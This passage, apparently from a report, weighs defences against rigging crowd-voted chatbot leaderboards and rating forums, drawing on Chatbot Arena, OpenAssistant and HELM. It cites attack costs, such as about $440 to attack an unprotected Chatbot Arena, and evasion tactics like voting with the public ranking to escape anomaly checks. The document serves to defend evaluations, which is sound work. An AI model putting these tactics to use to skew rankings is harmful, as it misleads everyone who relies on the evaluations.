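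The Borda count is therefore the hardest of these rules to rig by bribing voters, although Fleisig and colleagues could exploit it by adding candidates. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. HELM, a project that publishes such rankings, switched from win rates to mean scores in 2025 partly because adding or removing models could change the order. A forum choosing a rule should therefore consider whether an attacker could more easily add voters or examples. The percentages in this study don't carry over to a forum, because the study's voters are tasks rather than people.

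### What the defences stop and what they cost

| Defence | What it makes harder | What it doesn't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Duplicate accounts | Coordinated groups of real people | Less privacy, and fewer voters |
| Random assignment of examples | Concentrating votes on chosen examples | Groups large enough to be present everywhere | Members can't choose subjects they know well |
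| Hidden tallies | Following earlier votes | Persuasion outside the vote | Less public scrutiny while voting is open |
| Minimum turnout | Verdicts by a handful of people | False votes that count towards the minimum | More work, or fewer verdicts |
| Audits | Undetected manipulation | Attackers who imitate ordinary voters | Staff time and false accusations |

Identity checks work best when the number of votes per account is also limited. If an attack needs 3,000 votes and each account can cast 50, the attacker needs 60 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking Chatbot Arena without any protection would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the software that recognises the chatbots. Logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated voting) raise that cost, but a rich attacker can still hire real people. Members may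 also vote differently once they are no longer anonymous.

Random assignment makes an attacker do much more work for each useful vote. Because Chatbot Arena picks the chatbots, the simulated attacker needed 206,000 prompts to cast 3,127 votes. If accounts in the forum can choose their examples, ten duplicate accounts can cast ten votes on any one example. If the forum instead gives each account nine of the 100 examples at random, those accounts cast an average of 0.9 votes on any particular example. The forum must also limit skipping, or attackers can keep asking for new examples until they get the one they want. It should assign linked examples together, or it won't have the complete ballots it needs to check for contradictions.

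Hiding the tally until voting closes is easy and prevents the effect that Muchnik and colleagues measured. But it rules out methods in which members revise their votes as they watch the totals, and it makes it harder for members to notice a suspicious surge of votes.

With a minimum turnout of 30, ten duplicate accounts can no longer overturn a unanimous verdict, though they can still reverse a vote of 19 to 11. The same 900 votes now settle 30 examples instead of 100. A minimum also lets opponents block a reply by not voting, so that it never gets enough votes.

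An audit can start with the closest results. Huang and colleagues' method for finding influential votes took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 comparisons. The forum can then check the accounts behind those votes, or ask a new random sample of members to judge the example again. OpenAssistant gave its moderators a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports and down-votes.

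Automatic checks for unusual voting are riskier, because they assume that honest people have similar tastes. One proposed test marks voters as suspicious if fewer than 1% of ordinary users would vote as unusually as they do. In a forum of 900 honest members, about nine would fail by chance, and members with minority opinions would fail more often. Attackers could avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their own chatbot wasn't involved. Publishing slightly inaccurate rankings makes this easier to detect, but it also misleads everyone else.

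These defences do little to control what the archive contains, so the forum also needs rules for submissions. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena limit each company to about three private versions at once and publish every result. The forum could similarly limit how many examples each member submits, though this would also restrict helpful members. OpenAssistant used a lottery to choose which prompts to continue with, but people who submit more still have better odds in a lottery unless each person gets only one entry.

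Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that having many prompts in one language doesn't let them dominate. They also tested a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this version, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Grouping would help the forum with its 40 long replies, but someone has to choose the groups. If that person split the long replies into three groups and kept the short ones in one, long replies would get three-quarters of the weight.
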